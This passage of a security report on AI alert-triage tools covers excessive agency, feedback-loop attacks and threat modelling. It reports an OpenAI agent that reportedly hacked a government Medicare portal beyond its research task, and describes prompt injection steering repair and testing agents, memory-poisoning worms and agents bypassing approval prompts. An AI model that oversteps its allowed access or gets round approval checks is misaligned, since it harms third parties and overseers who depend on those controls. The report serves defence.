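The budget is weak because it relies on identifying the source. MITRE recommends limits by user, key or another authenticated identity (AML.M0004), and a failed login has none of these. An attacker with thousands of addresses could stay under the limit at each one, and the tool would have to fall back on severity or score. A budget per username would be worse, because the attacker chooses the username. They could use up the budget for a real employee's account and then attack that account unobserved.

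Ordinary software can apply fixed rules to all 5,000 unread alerts at almost no cost, and send an analyst any that involve an administrator's account or a successful login after failed attempts. If the rules picked out 2%, analysts would have 100 more alerts to read, or a little over eight hours of work. The rules find only patterns that somebody foresaw, so the other 4,900 alerts should stay open. Once the flood stops, the tool can process them within a day using its normal spare capacity.

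MITRE recommends testing such limits with a controlled flood in a red team exercise (AML.M0035). The SOC should include in the flood a few alerts that imitate a real intrusion, some with low scores, and measure how long each takes to reach an analyst.

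## Excessive agency: when the tool can do more than its task needs

OWASP defines excessive agency as a vulnerability that lets a language model's "unexpected, ambiguous or manipulated outputs" lead to damaging actions, regardless of why the model produced those outputs. An attacker may have planted text or compromised another agent, or the model may have made a mistake. OWASP attributes the vulnerability to excessive functionality, excessive permissions and excessive autonomy.

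A tool has excessive functionality if it can perform operations its task doesn't require. For example, a SOC might give its triage assistant a log-search connector that can also delete logs. OWASP's examples include plugins left over from a trial and plugins that are meant to run one command but don't block others. OWASP advises against open-ended functions such as a general command line, which can do almost anything the server can.

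A tool's permissions are the actions its account is allowed to take in other systems. If a file analyser logs in to the case database as an administrator to look up earlier cases, it can also rewrite them, even if its developers only meant it to read them. The example tool has a similar fault, because it can disable any account in the company, including those of the administrators who would have to undo its mistakes.

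A tool has excessive autonomy if it takes high-impact actions without an independent check. A phishing filter that deletes a message from every mailbox as soon as the model classifies it as malicious has more autonomy than one that holds the message for an analyst to review.

Each cause has its own remedy, and none of them consists of instructing the model to behave safely. OWASP recommends that the system receiving a request check it against a policy, instead of relying on the model to decide what is allowed. If the company's directory blocks the tool from disabling an administrator's account, text in a username can't override that block. OWASP also recommends monitoring and rate limits, but only to limit damage.

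### Why ATLAS has no technique of this name

Excessive agency is a property of a tool's design, while ATLAS techniques are attacker actions, so ATLAS lists ways to exploit excessive agency. The table gives MITRE's main entries as of July 2026, except the one for sending data out through tools.

| ATLAS entry | What the attacker does | Added | Maturity |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Agent Tool Invocation (AML.T0053) | Gets an agent to use tools the attacker may have no direct access to | October 2023 | Demonstrated |
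| Data Destruction via AI Agent Tool Invocation (AML.T0101) | Destroys data through an agent's tools | November 2025 | Realized |
| Modify AI Agent Configuration (AML.T0081) | Changes an agent's settings, for example to turn off human approval | September 2025 | Demonstrated |

The maturity labels are slightly inconsistent. Destroying data through an agent's tool is labeled realized, and it requires invoking the tool, so a SOC should treat tool invocation as realized too.

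MITRE has good reasons to leave excessive agency out of its techniques. A SOC can look for an attacker's actions in its logs, but a design fault may leave no trace until something goes wrong. Whether a power is excessive also depends on the task. A tool that responds to break-ins needs the power to disable accounts, while one that writes summaries does not, yet an attacker would exploit that power the same way in either tool.

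ATLAS covers excessive agency in its mitigations, three of which (AML.M0026 to M0028) recommend giving agents and their tools only the permissions they need. A team that searches only the techniques will miss this advice. It will also find no technique for a tool that deletes logs by mistake, because no attacker is involved. OWASP's definition of excessive agency does cover that case.

The distinction between condition and act does not hold when an attacker changes an agent's configuration. Turning off human approval, for example, creates excessive autonomy in a tool that may have been well designed. The change affects every agent that shares the settings and can outlast any one of them. A SOC should therefore regularly compare the live settings with the approved ones.

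### Turning automated response against its owner

An attacker can exploit a tool's powers without getting the model to follow any instructions. If a tool disconnects machines from the network when they appear to be compromised, an attacker can use convincing false evidence to make it disconnect a healthy one. The people who depend on that machine then can't work, even though the attacker never broke into it.

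Accounts are an easier target, since anyone can type the finance director's username into a login page. Older systems that lock an account after several failed logins have the same weakness. A language model might do better because it can use the account's history, but its input also includes text that the attacker chose.

The worst targets are the systems the SOC relies on. If the example tool isolated the SIEM, the analysts would lose their view of the rest of the network. The case record would look like a successful response to an attack, so they might take some time to realise that an attacker had caused the isolation.

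### False repairs in healthy systems

The best evidence on misled agents with real powers comes from Pasquini and colleagues' study of IT repair agents, first published in August 2025. The agents chose the attacker's harmful repair in 90% of 180 trials. The applications had no faults when the trials began. The attacker's requests both caused the errors that raised the alert and put the false explanation in the logs.

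The researchers tested every combination of three applications, two agent designs, two models and three harmful repairs, five times each. The table shows the success rate for each.

| What varied | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Application | Social network 97%, online shop 92%, hotel booking 82% |
| Agent design | ReAct 91%, Flash 89% |
| Model | GPT-4o 96%, GPT-4.1 84% |
| Harmful repair | Returning to a vulnerable software version 93%, adding a malicious software source 88%, weakening security settings 88% |

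The hotel application did best partly because the attacker could only get text into its records of requested web addresses, where encoding garbled it. Pasquini and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the agent proposed or carried out the intended repair, so the 90% figure doesn't measure how often attackers would take over a system whose staff review each proposal. Another language model judged whether each repair matched the intended one, and the researchers found no errors in the 20 judgements they checked by hand.

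All the agents could run general commands, which OWASP advises against. An agent that could only restart services or restore approved versions couldn't have added a malicious software source, however convincing the false explanation was. The study didn't test this kind of restriction.

The paper tested AIOpsShield, the defence described earlier that replaces outsiders' text with neutral labels. Setting up the shield produced 84 rules for the social network, 12 for the hotel and 132 for the shop. The shield doesn't protect against an attacker who controls one of the agent's tools or another of its input sources.

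Pasquini and colleagues expect their attacks to work on SOCs run by AI, which read the same kinds of data. That is plausible, though they didn't test it.

*Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a system that restricts cloud-engineering agents by limiting their permissions and isolating them from other systems. In its evaluation, every run ended in either a verified deployment or a logged failure after a limited number of retries. This is good evidence that the system fails in an orderly way, but not that it can withstand deception.

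### Testing agents misled by their targets

Testing agents need broad powers to look for weaknesses, and they choose their next step based on what the target sends back. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (2026) explains that misleading content in the target can therefore redirect an agent without any change to its model. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) reports that all 14 prompt injection variants tried against such agents succeeded.

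Later results are more mixed. In *AgentTrap*, Wang, Yu and Sun (2026) built a honeypot, a decoy that attracts intruders, to deceive testing agents that attackers might use. They designed it to trick each agent into revealing its API key, a secret code that gives software access to an online service. They tested eight agents with two models each, running each combination three times. The agents revealed a key in 9 of 48 runs (18.8%).

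Only two agents, CAI and PentestAgent, gave up keys, in 9 of their 12 combined runs. CAI did so in 5 of its 6 runs, even though its instructions to the model included checking replies for malicious content.

The other six agents never revealed a key. In three of them (AIDA, Claude Code and PentestGPT), the model recognised the request as an attempt to steal credentials and refused. A fourth, Strix, ran its attack tools in a sandbox with no access to the key, so it couldn't have revealed it even if the model had been fooled.

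It is hard to tell how much the three agents' designs helped, because they used Claude models, while CAI and PentestAgent used DeepSeek models. Strix is a better comparison because it used the same DeepSeek models as the two that failed. But two other agents on those models also kept their keys, and Wang and colleagues don't explain why. Each combination was also run only three times. The argument for isolation doesn't depend on these rates, because if the part of the agent that communicates with the target can't read the key, repeated attempts to deceive it won't help.

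The survey also describes a system that audits a testing agent's recorded actions against European law and adds corrections to its next prompt. This may help when the agent is working as intended, but a manipulated model can fail to follow the corrections, while a sandbox restricts the agent's actions whatever the model outputs. A SOC's own testing agent needs the same isolation, because an intruder may already be inside one of the systems it tests.

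### Agents that overstep without an attacker

An agent can also exceed its task when nobody has misled it. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that in June 2026 an OpenAI agent hacked the Australian government's Medicare Statistics Portal and accessed public and non-public files. The agent was working on a health research task, according to Health Tech World's *OpenAI agent hacks government health portal* (2026).

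OpenAI angered officials by taking months to disclose the incident, according to *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’* (Kobie, 2026). *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (Hollingworth, 2026) adds that three other government systems were potentially compromised.

The incident fits OWASP's definition, which doesn't require an attacker. It is harder to classify in ATLAS, whose techniques describe what adversaries do. The agent intruded on the portal, but no outside adversary directed it.

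After an attack on an agent, the SOC should look for the text the attacker planted and any stored copies of it. If the agent went beyond its task without being attacked, there is no planted text to find, so the SOC should examine the agent's task, instructions and earlier runs.

Limiting what the agent can reach helps in both cases. But a list of the permissions its owner granted would not have been enough here, because the non-public files belonged to someone else. The owner also has to restrict which outside systems the agent can contact and what it can send them.

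### Speed against the cost of wrong actions

The case for letting security tools act on their own is that attackers don't wait for approval. An intruder who gets in at 3 a.m. may reach several more machines before an analyst reads the first alert, and attackers can now automate their work. In Wang and colleagues' tests, the attacking agents broke into the undefended application in 46 of 48 runs without a human directing each step. The application had a deliberate weakness, so the result is little evidence of how the agents would do against well-protected systems.

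The case against autonomy is that a wrong action can do as much harm as an attack. A SOC can compare the two risks for each kind of action. Let *p* be the probability that an alert is a real attack, *L* the extra loss from waiting for approval if it is, and *C* the cost of acting if it isn't. Acting immediately is better on average when:

*p* × *L* > (1 − *p*) × *C*, or equivalently *p* > *C* / (*C* + *L*)

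If wrongly isolating a laptop costs $200 in lost work and waiting during a real attack costs $5,000, immediate isolation is worthwhile when the probability of a real attack is above about 4%. For a server that takes customers' payments, the figures might be $50,000 and $100,000, and the probability would have to be above 33%. The same tool could therefore reasonably isolate laptops automatically but ask before isolating the server.

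But an attacker can change *p*. Suppose 10 of 20 alerts of some type are normally real, so *p* is 50%. If an attacker adds 180 convincing false ones, *p* falls to 5%. Automatic isolation would still be barely worthwhile for laptops, but a serious mistake for payment servers. The formula also treats each action separately, but isolating 190 healthy laptops at once could cost far more than 190 times $200.

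In OWASP's announcement of its 2026 list, Michael Bargury of Zenity advises limiting in advance which systems and data a deceived agent could affect. A SOC can decide beforehand how much harm one wrong action could do, even though nobody can measure *p* reliably while an attacker is manipulating the evidence.

### What human approval can miss

MITRE recommends that a person approve an agent's actions before it takes them (AML.M0029). It accepts that this takes staff time, and suggests matching the level of approval to an action's possible consequences. Minor, repetitive tasks may need little oversight, while those with very serious consequences may need approval from several people in different organisations.

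Approval is weakest when the reviewer sees only what the model wrote. In Pasquini and colleagues' study, the agents often added accurate details of their own to the attacker's false explanation, such as the exact version of the server software. The researchers expect this to make the false repair more likely to pass human review, though they didn't test it on people. A reviewer should see the original records next to the recommendation and have enough time to read them. If the example tool proposed 50 urgent actions a day and each took five minutes to check, the reviewer would need more than four hours a day.

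An agent may also get around the approval step. In July 2026 MITRE expanded its entry on tool invocation to cover agents that open other applications indirectly, for instance through special links. Opening an application this way can avoid the usual request for confirmation. The approval check is safer in the system that carries out the action, where the agent can't bypass it.

MITRE also recommends restricting an agent's tools once untrusted data enters its prompt (AML.M0030). Applied strictly to the example tool, this rule would end automatic response, since almost any alert may contain an outsider's text. A more practical rule would allow automatic action only with supporting evidence that an outsider can't easily write, such as a record from the endpoint software that a known malicious program ran on the machine.

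### Permissions for the example tool

The table sets limits for the example tool according to how hard each action is to undo.

| Level | Examples | Harm if the tool is misled | Permission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read | The alert, the account's recent history, past cases | Private data may leak | Read-only access, limited to records relevant to the alert |
| Recommend | A verdict, or a proposal to isolate a machine | An analyst may accept bad advice | Allowed for every alert, with the original records alongside |
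| Reversible action | Closing an alert, isolating a laptop, disabling an ordinary employee's account | An intruder goes unnoticed, or staff can't work | Automatic only with independent evidence and within fixed limits |
| Irreversible action | Wiping a machine, deleting logs or emails | Permanent loss of data or evidence | None |

The tool's current powers are all at the first three levels, but several are too broad. It should not be able to disable administrators' accounts or isolate the SIEM, payment servers and other essential machines. It could still recommend those actions, and an analyst would carry them out through another system.

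An analyst can reopen a closed alert with one click, but a wrong closure will probably stand because the analysts recheck only 2% of closed cases. An employee whose laptop stops working will call the help desk, but nobody calls about an alert that the tool closed by mistake. The SOC should therefore count an action as reversible only if somebody is likely to notice the mistake in time to undo it.

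For laptops, the SOC might allow five automatic isolations in any hour, each ending after an hour unless an analyst confirms it. Unconfirmed decisions could then keep at most five healthy laptops offline at once. An attacker could use up this allowance with false alarms before starting a real intrusion, so the system should alert an analyst as soon as it reaches the limit. Ending isolations after an hour is also a risk, because a compromised laptop would reconnect if nobody responded. A SOC with no night shift should either make overnight isolations last until morning or pay someone to be on call.

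Triage doesn't require the tool to take irreversible actions. If a machine has to be wiped, a person should do it with their own login, so that an attacker can't wipe machines by changing the tool's settings.

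## Feedback-loop attacks: when a tool's output becomes its later input

If the example tool wrongly closes an alert, that mistake can cause others. The tool stores each verdict and may retrieve it as a past case for a later alert, and the SOC retrains the scoring model on the stored verdicts. An attacker who causes one mistake may therefore benefit from later ones without doing anything more.

The term "feedback-loop attack" has no standard definition. A workable one has three conditions:

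- **Influence:** an attacker influences something the tool produces.
- **Return:** that output, or somebody's reaction to it, later becomes input to the same tool or group of tools.
- **Extra trust:** the returning input gets more trust than whatever the attacker first supplied.

Trust here means how far an input can change the result before anything checks it. A username from a failed login is text from an unknown outsider. If that text causes the tool to close the alert, the tool later receives the stored verdict as a past SOC decision, and nothing in the verdict shows that an outsider influenced it.

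### Cases that meet only two conditions

Suppose false evidence leads the example tool to disable an employee's account. The employee's phone keeps trying to log in, and the failures raise new alerts. The attack's effect returns to the tool as input and may grow, but the new alerts are trusted no more than any others. This is a form of alert flooding, and it stops when the SOC restores the account.

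According to MITRE, researchers at Cybernews got Lenovo's customer service chatbot to write a reply containing harmful web code in August 2025. The system saved the reply in the chat history. When a human support agent opened the history, the code ran in the agent's browser and could have let an outsider take over the agent's session. The system trusted the chatbot's reply more than it should trust a customer's message, but the attack was not a feedback loop because the reply never went back into the model.

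The loop can also start by accident, without an attacker's influence. A tool can close a real alert by mistake, store the verdict and then repeat the error. The damage and the repairs are the same as after an attack, and the SOC may never find out whether an attacker was involved.

Extra trust is the most debatable condition. Without it, planted text in almost any chatbot conversation would count as a feedback-loop attack, because the model rereads its earlier replies at every turn. A training label clearly gets extra trust, since it skips checks that a new alert goes through. But trust can be hard to measure when the output returns in a language model's prompt, because nobody can easily tell how much weight the model gives one passage over another.

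Much ordinary data poisoning also falls outside the definition. For example, Souly and colleagues wrote the poisoned documents for their experiments themselves, so no model's output came back as input.

### Six loops in security tools

| Loop | What returns | Why it gets more trust |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining | The tool's verdicts, as training labels | Training treats them as correct answers |
| Corrections and suppression lists | Analysts' decisions about earlier alerts | They come from staff and may stop similar alerts altogether |
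| Past cases | Stored verdicts | They appear in the prompt as precedents |
| Shared verdicts | Other vendors' labels | Several products seem to agree independently |
| Response actions | Logs of what the tool did | They come from the organisation's own systems |
| Agents' reports | Another agent's findings | They look like a colleague's work |

In the example tool, the scoring model's score goes into the language model's prompt, and the language model's verdict later becomes a label for retraining the scoring model. If a low score contributes to a wrong "harmless" verdict, the next round of training treats the low score as correct. If the tool closed all 300,000 of a month's alerts, analysts would recheck 6,000, leaving 294,000 unverified labels.

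nccdavid (2024), in *Analyzing AI Application Threat Models*, a paper from the security company NCC Group, calls a related attack "model skewing": corrupting a continuously trained model through the data it receives in normal use. The paper also describes users abusing a rating system by giving high scores to malicious responses. That would meet all three conditions if the ratings feed into training. In a SOC, though, only staff can usually rate the tool's answers, so an outsider would have to mislead an analyst or take over an account.

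A suppression list sets which patterns no longer raise alerts in the SIEM. Analysts reasonably add a pattern when it keeps causing false alarms. If an attacker caused those alarms, the new entry may hide a later attack that matches the same pattern. A correction can also go wrong without an attacker prompting it. Cylance appears to have exempted one harmless program, which Skylight then used to disguise malware.

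A tool that consults past cases can retrieve the false verdict the same day it is stored. If that verdict leads the tool to close a second real alert, the store holds two false precedents, which seem to confirm each other although both come from the same mistake.

Verdicts shared between vendors can create the same false impression of agreement. Lan and colleagues showed that some products' wrong verdicts can poison another's training data, but they didn't test whether the resulting errors return to the original engines. The VirusTotal case is even weaker evidence.

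When the example tool disables an account, the action creates a log entry. A later alert about that account may then include a history of "suspected compromise", which looks like independent evidence but only repeats the tool's earlier verdict. An attacker who gets an innocent employee's account disabled once may find it easier to get it disabled again.

When agents read each other's reports, they can make an outsider's claim look like a finding. In Pasquini and colleagues' study, agents added accurate details to the attackers' false explanations. A second agent reading such a report would see a better-supported claim than the one the attacker had supplied. If the first agent later read the second's conclusion, it would be reading a claim that it had passed on itself.

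nccdavid recommends treating a language model as a potential threat actor whenever it handles untrusted data. Applied to these loops, the advice means that a model's output deserves no more trust than the least trustworthy text the model read to produce it. This would remove the extra trust that the attack depends on. Applied strictly, it would also make most of the example tool's past cases useless as precedents, because almost every alert contains text from outside.

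### Earlier loops outside security

*Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, a 2015 paper by engineers at Google, warned of accidental loops in which a model influences the data it later trains on. It used the term "hidden feedback loops" for those in which two systems influence each other indirectly through the world. If one system chooses the products on a web page and another chooses the reviews, a change to either affects what users click on, and so what the other learns. The example tool's two models are connected more directly, but their owners could also overlook the connection if different teams ran them.

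Tay is the best-known case of people exploiting this kind of learning. Microsoft released the chatbot on Twitter in March 2016, and its conversations directly influenced what it wrote. In a coordinated attack that MITRE attributes to users of the web forum 4chan, people sent Tay abusive messages until it wrote similar ones to other users. Microsoft withdrew it within 24 hours of launch and apologised.

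It is unclear whether Tay meets all three conditions. The attackers clearly influenced its output, and strangers' messages came to shape how it spoke to everyone. But MITRE's account doesn't establish that Tay also learned from its own replies or from people's reactions to them. The attackers' original messages may have been enough to corrupt it. Tay is therefore good evidence that hostile users can corrupt a system that learns from them, but weaker evidence about feedback loops.

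Morris II is a clearer example. In March 2024, Stav Cohen, Ron Bitton and Ben Nassi published a worm (a program or text that spreads by copying itself) that targets email assistants based on language models. In their demonstration, it spread from one assistant to another and leaked private data without any user clicking on anything. The assistants' output became input to other assistants, and a message from a known correspondent would probably get more trust than one from a stranger. The worm was a research exercise, and MITRE doesn't record it as an incident.

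In a 2025 demonstration called ZombieAgent, researchers at the security company Radware planted false memories in ChatGPT that lasted across chat sessions and caused it to leak private data repeatedly. They also showed how the attack could spread by email to a victim's contacts. Like Morris II, this was a laboratory attack on a general-purpose assistant. A triage tool that only writes verdicts to a case store has fewer ways to spread malicious text, although the text may stay in the store for longer.

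### Evidence on security tools

No attacker is publicly known to have carried out a complete feedback-loop attack on a SOC's language-model tool. Such an attack could be hard to recognise because each false verdict would agree with earlier ones.

Laboratory studies have mostly tested the steps separately. Pandey and Bhujang got a model to misjudge log entries but didn't feed the wrong answers back to it. Karlsen and Eilertsen poisoned the training data themselves to make models ignore one user's alerts. Ruan and colleagues started their memory tests with a false memory already in place.

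These results show that each step can work, but not that one attacker can complete them all. Suppose planted text changes a verdict 30% of the time, the tool later retrieves that verdict for a relevant alert half the time, and the false case then changes the new verdict 20% of the time. If the steps are independent, only 3% of attempts complete all three. That would still be worthwhile for an attacker who can easily cause hundreds of failed logins.

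Ruan and colleagues' defence is a feedback loop, because a language model rewrites it using records of failed runs. The records contain text from attackers, so an attacker might influence the new rules as well as the agent. The researchers assume that an attacker cannot modify the software around the model. This assumption is reasonable in their tests, where the records came from a benchmark, but it would be less safe in a SOC, where the system would learn from failures caused by real attackers.

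### How ATLAS divides the class

The July 2026 release of ATLAS has no technique for the loop as a whole. It covers parts of it in several entries.

| ATLAS entry | Part of the loop it covers | Maturity |
|---|---|---|
| Training Data Poisoning (AML.T0020) | Tampering with training data, labels or feedback | Realized |
| Erode AI Model Integrity (AML.T0031) | Wearing down a model's performance and its owner's confidence over time | Realized |
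| Erode Dataset Integrity (AML.T0059) | Making a dataset less useful and less trusted | Demonstrated |
| LLM Prompt Self-Replication (AML.T0061) | Planted text that a model copies into its output | Demonstrated |
| RAG Poisoning (AML.T0070) | False material in a retrieval store | Demonstrated |
| AI Agent Context Poisoning (AML.T0080) | False material in an agent's memory or conversation | Demonstrated |
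| AI Agent Tool Data Poisoning (AML.T0099) | False data behind a tool that an agent queries | Feasible |

In July 2026, MITRE revised Training Data Poisoning to include attackers who "manipulate feedback and data-collection processes". An older version, *Poison Training Data*, which MITRE's D3FEND catalogue of defences reproduces, mentions only changes to the data or its labels. The new wording covers an attacker who corrupts analysts' corrections before retraining. It also covers many attacks that aren't loops, because it doesn't require the model's own output to become its later input.

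The "realized" labels in the table don't supply the missing evidence on security tools, because MITRE's definition doesn't require the incident to have involved such a tool.

ATLAS uses the word "loop" to describe a different attack, Agentic Resource Consumption (AML.T0034.002), in which an attacker gets an agent to keep delegating tasks to itself. This wastes computing power and money, and can happen within a single task. In a feedback-loop attack, a false verdict can return as input weeks later and may use no extra computing power.

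A single attack on the example tool could need several framework entries. The first is for the indirect prompt injection that closes an alert. Saving the false verdict in the case store is RAG Poisoning, and retraining the scoring model on it is Training Data Poisoning. If analysts eventually stop relying on the tool, Erode AI Model Integrity also applies. Four separate labels don't show that one wrong answer caused the later problems, so a SOC might delete the stored case but leave the retrained model in use.

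In its ATLAS case study data, MITRE already lists which later steps each step leads to, so it could record a loop as a step that leads back to an earlier one, without adding a new technique. A separate technique would be easier to find, but it would overlap with most of the entries in the table.

MITRE advises watching for an agent that repeatedly writes its own memories, which is close to the problem here. But the example tool is meant to store 10,000 of its own verdicts a day, so the number of writes alone would be a poor warning sign.

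### OWASP's cascading failures

NIST's taxonomy and OWASP's two lists have no separate entry for the loop either. The closest is cascading failures, in OWASP's agentic list.

"Cascade" describes how far a fault spreads, while "loop" describes whether it returns to its source. If one agent misled a second, which misled a third, the fault would cascade, but it would not loop unless something returned to the first agent. The example tool could also create a loop on its own by repeatedly misleading itself through its case store, which wouldn't fit the usual picture of a cascade because no other agent is involved.

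They overlap when two agents keep reinforcing each other's mistake. OWASP's entry suits that case well and also covers accidents, which a SOC needs to plan for. But a team that uses it as a checklist may examine only the connections between agents and miss a tool that reads its own old verdicts.

### Counting the errors

Suppose an attacker gets the example tool to close 100 real alerts as harmless. Analysts recheck 2% of closed cases at random, so on average they find 2 of the 100. The probability that they find at least one is:

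1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 87%

The SOC will therefore probably learn that something is wrong, but about 98 false verdicts will stay in the store. This estimate assumes that analysts recognise every error they recheck. They may miss some, especially if they consult the same past cases as the tool.

Now suppose each stored error causes *r* further wrong closures on average, and each of those also causes *r* more. The total is:

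100 + 100*r* + 100*r*² + … = 100 / (1 − *r*), for *r* below 1

The table shows how the total grows with each round, meaning one generation of errors caused by the one before.

| *r* | After 5 rounds | After 10 rounds | Eventual total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 0.5 | 197 | 200 | 200 |
| 0.9 | 469 | 686 | 1,000 |
| 1.1 | 772 | 1,853 | No limit in the formula |

A small change in *r* matters much more when *r* is close to 1. When *r* is 1 or above, the formula has no upper limit, although in practice the number of similar alerts would set one.

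The formula assumes that *r* stays constant, that nobody corrects an error, and that no wrong closure is counted twice when two false cases contribute to it. It also leaves out retraining, which could affect many alerts at once instead of passing errors from case to case.

Nobody has measured *r* for a real triage tool, but the example tool's numbers allow a rough calculation. The tool retrieves 50,000 past cases a day and stores 10,000 new ones, so over the long run it retrieves each case about five times on average. A false case would have to cause a new wrong closure in 10% of its retrievals for *r* to reach 0.5, and in 18% for *r* to reach 0.9.

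Those rates look too high for ordinary traffic. Most alerts are false alarms, and a past case wrongly labeled "harmless" does no damage when the new alert really is harmless. The rate could be much higher during a sustained attack, when the alerts most similar to the mislabeled case may be real ones from the same attacker. Some cases are also retrieved more often than others, and a mislabeled case that matches a common kind of alert could be retrieved hundreds of times.

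Deleting the errors that analysts happen to find makes little difference to the total. If they deleted 2% of false verdicts before the tool could retrieve them, *r* would fall only from 0.9 to 0.882, and the eventual total from 1,000 to about 850.

The recheck is more useful for estimating the total number of errors. In a 2% sample, each error found represents about 50 overall, so two errors suggest a total of about 100. With so few found, though, the real number could easily be 30 or 300.

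## Writing a threat model that covers feedback loops

Random rechecks will miss most of the errors a feedback loop produces, so the SOC needs to find the loops before an attacker uses them. Threat modeling is the natural way to find them, but the usual method tends to leave loops out.

### Why a one-way diagram misses loops

A first data-flow diagram of the example tool would probably run from left to right. The login page sends events to the SIEM, the SIEM sends an alert across the trust boundary to the tool, and the tool sends a verdict to the case store.

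This diagram has no arrow from the case store back to the prompt because whoever drew it was thinking about a single alert, for which the verdict is the last step. Retraining is even easier to forget, because it happens once a month and another team may run it.

The team should add the missing arrow and mark it as untrusted until somebody has checked the verdict. The SOC owns both ends of the arrow, so it doesn't seem to cross a trust boundary, and the usual method only covers arrows that do. nccdavid uses the term "persistent world" for a system in which one person's input can affect what the model tells others, through continuous training or through shared data that an attacker can change. The example tool has both of these routes.

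The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with agencies from the US, UK, Canada and New Zealand, warns that risks in agent systems often come from interactions between components. It calls traditional component-level analysis "insufficient" and recommends System Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a safety engineering method. In STPA, analysts diagram what each part of a system controls and what feedback it receives, then ask when an ordinary command would cause harm. In the example tool, closing an alert is a command and the past cases are feedback, so the diagram should include the return arrow from the start. The guide doesn't work through an example, and a small SOC may find the full method too slow.

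### What STRIDE catches and misses

STRIDE, which Microsoft developed in the late 1990s, is a list of six kinds of threat to check for at each component or trust boundary. The table applies it to the case store, assuming that an outsider's text has caused the tool to store a false verdict.

| Threat | Question about the case store | Does the question expose the loop? |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing (posing as someone else) | Can anyone else log in as the tool? | No, the real tool wrote the verdict |
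| Tampering (improperly changing data) | Can anyone alter a stored verdict? | Only if the team also asks what influenced the verdict |
| Repudiation (denying an action) | Do the logs show who wrote each verdict? | No, they correctly name the tool |
| Information disclosure | Can outsiders read the cases? | No |
| Denial of service | Can anyone make the store unusable? | No |
| Elevation of privilege (gaining powers) | Can anyone gain authority they shouldn't have? | Possibly, since an outsider's claim has become a SOC precedent |

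STRIDE is good at finding ordinary weaknesses, such as a case store that any employee can edit. It can miss a feedback loop because every component may be working as designed. The tool has permission to write verdicts, and the store saves them correctly. An experienced analyst could still record the loop under tampering or elevation of privilege, but the method doesn't prompt them to look for it.

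*Applying MAESTRO to Real-World Agentic AI Threat Models* (Leath and Huang, 2026) says that STRIDE works best when trust boundaries don't change. An agent chooses which tools to call while it runs, so planted text can influence which boundaries its data crosses.

### What MAESTRO catches and misses

The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, publishes MAESTRO, a framework for agent systems. MAESTRO divides a system into seven layers: foundation models, data operations, agent frameworks, deployment infrastructure, evaluation and observability, security and compliance, and the agent ecosystem. Analysts look for threats in each layer and for attacks that pass from one layer to another.

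Leath and Huang built MAESTRO into TITO, a program that scans source code for threats. They ran it on a typical agent that could run commands, edit files, browse the web, query a database and send notifications. TITO found 24 assets, 169 data flows between them and nine threats. In one threat, a prompt injection could influence which tools the agent chose and so affect outside systems. The agent also saved its conversations, so one injection could influence every later session.

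This is much closer to a feedback loop than anything STRIDE covers. But Leath and Huang were promoting their own tool, and they don't report trying any of the attacks or comparing the results with those of a team using STRIDE alone.

MAESTRO also has weaknesses for this purpose. A MAESTRO analysis can show that an injection persists in memory without showing that the text is trusted more when it returns than it was at first. The layers can be ambiguous. Leath and Huang describe layer 4 as deployment infrastructure in one place and as the agent's interaction with tools and its environment in another, so two teams could file the same threat under different layers.

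TITO concentrates on the first three layers because those are the ones visible in code. It would probably miss the suppression list, where the loop runs through an analyst's decision and a setting in the SIEM. A SOC can use STRIDE for single components and MAESTRO for chains of events, but it should search for loops separately.

### A procedure for finding loops

The procedure below combines advice from several guides. Its diagram comes from ordinary threat modelling, and MITRE recommends recording where data came from. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) advises organisations to "identify, map, and restrict potential persistence mechanisms", meaning the ways an agent's influence could outlast its task.

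1. **Draw every flow.** Include arrows from outputs back to storage, and flows that pass through people or run only occasionally.
2. **Mark attacker-written fields.** Follow each one through the diagram, and mark any output that it can influence.
3. **List each closed path.** A closed path is a route along the arrows that returns to where it started.
4. **Record four facts about each path.** These are who can write to it, how long an entry lasts, who checks it and how the SOC can undo it.
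5. **Describe the attack.** State the route, the weakness and the harm in plain words, then add the framework identifiers.

Loops are easy to miss in a crowded diagram, but an analyst can find them mechanically by crossing out any box that has no incoming arrows or no outgoing arrows, along with its remaining arrows, and repeating until no more boxes qualify. If any boxes are left, the diagram contains at least one loop, and every remaining box is on a loop or on a path between loops.

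The example tool's diagram has eight main boxes: the login page, SIEM, scoring model, language model, case store, analysts, suppression list and the systems that carry out responses. Only the login page can be crossed out, because the other seven boxes are all on loops. A left-to-right drawing might not show any of these loops.

### The example tool's four loops

The remaining arrows form four main loops. The first table gives the facts from step 4.

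| Loop | Who can write to it | How long an entry lasts | Who checks it | How the SOC undoes it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored cases | The tool, and indirectly anyone who can cause an alert | Until someone deletes it | Analysts, for 2% of closed cases | Delete the case and recheck the verdicts that used it |
| Monthly retraining | The same people, through the case store | Until the SOC retrains without the false label | Analysts, for the same 2% | Restore an earlier scoring model or retrain |
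| Suppression list | Analysts, and indirectly anyone who can cause repeated false alarms | Until someone removes it | Nobody, once an analyst has added it | Remove the entry and search the logs for attacks it hid |
| Response actions | The tool, and indirectly anyone who can mislead it | As long as the account's history includes it | Usually the employee who loses access | Restore the account and correct its history |

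An outsider can influence all four loops without logging in to anything. The suppression list has the weakest checks, although it involves the most human judgement. An analyst may add an entry for a good reason that nobody remembers months later.

The second table covers step 5. Its identifiers come from the July 2026 release of ATLAS, NIST's 2025 taxonomy, OWASP's 2026 lists and version 20 of ATT&CK.

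| Loop | Route | Weakness | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored cases | Text in an alert causes a false verdict, which the tool later retrieves (AML.T0051.001, AML.T0070) | The tool treats unchecked verdicts as precedents (OWASP agentic list, memory and context poisoning) | The tool closes more true alerts (NISTAML.02, ATT&CK Defense Impairment) |
| Monthly retraining | False verdicts become training labels (AML.T0020, NISTAML.013) | Training treats unchecked verdicts as correct (OWASP LLM list, data and model poisoning) | The scoring model underrates some attacks (NISTAML.02, ATT&CK Defense Impairment) |
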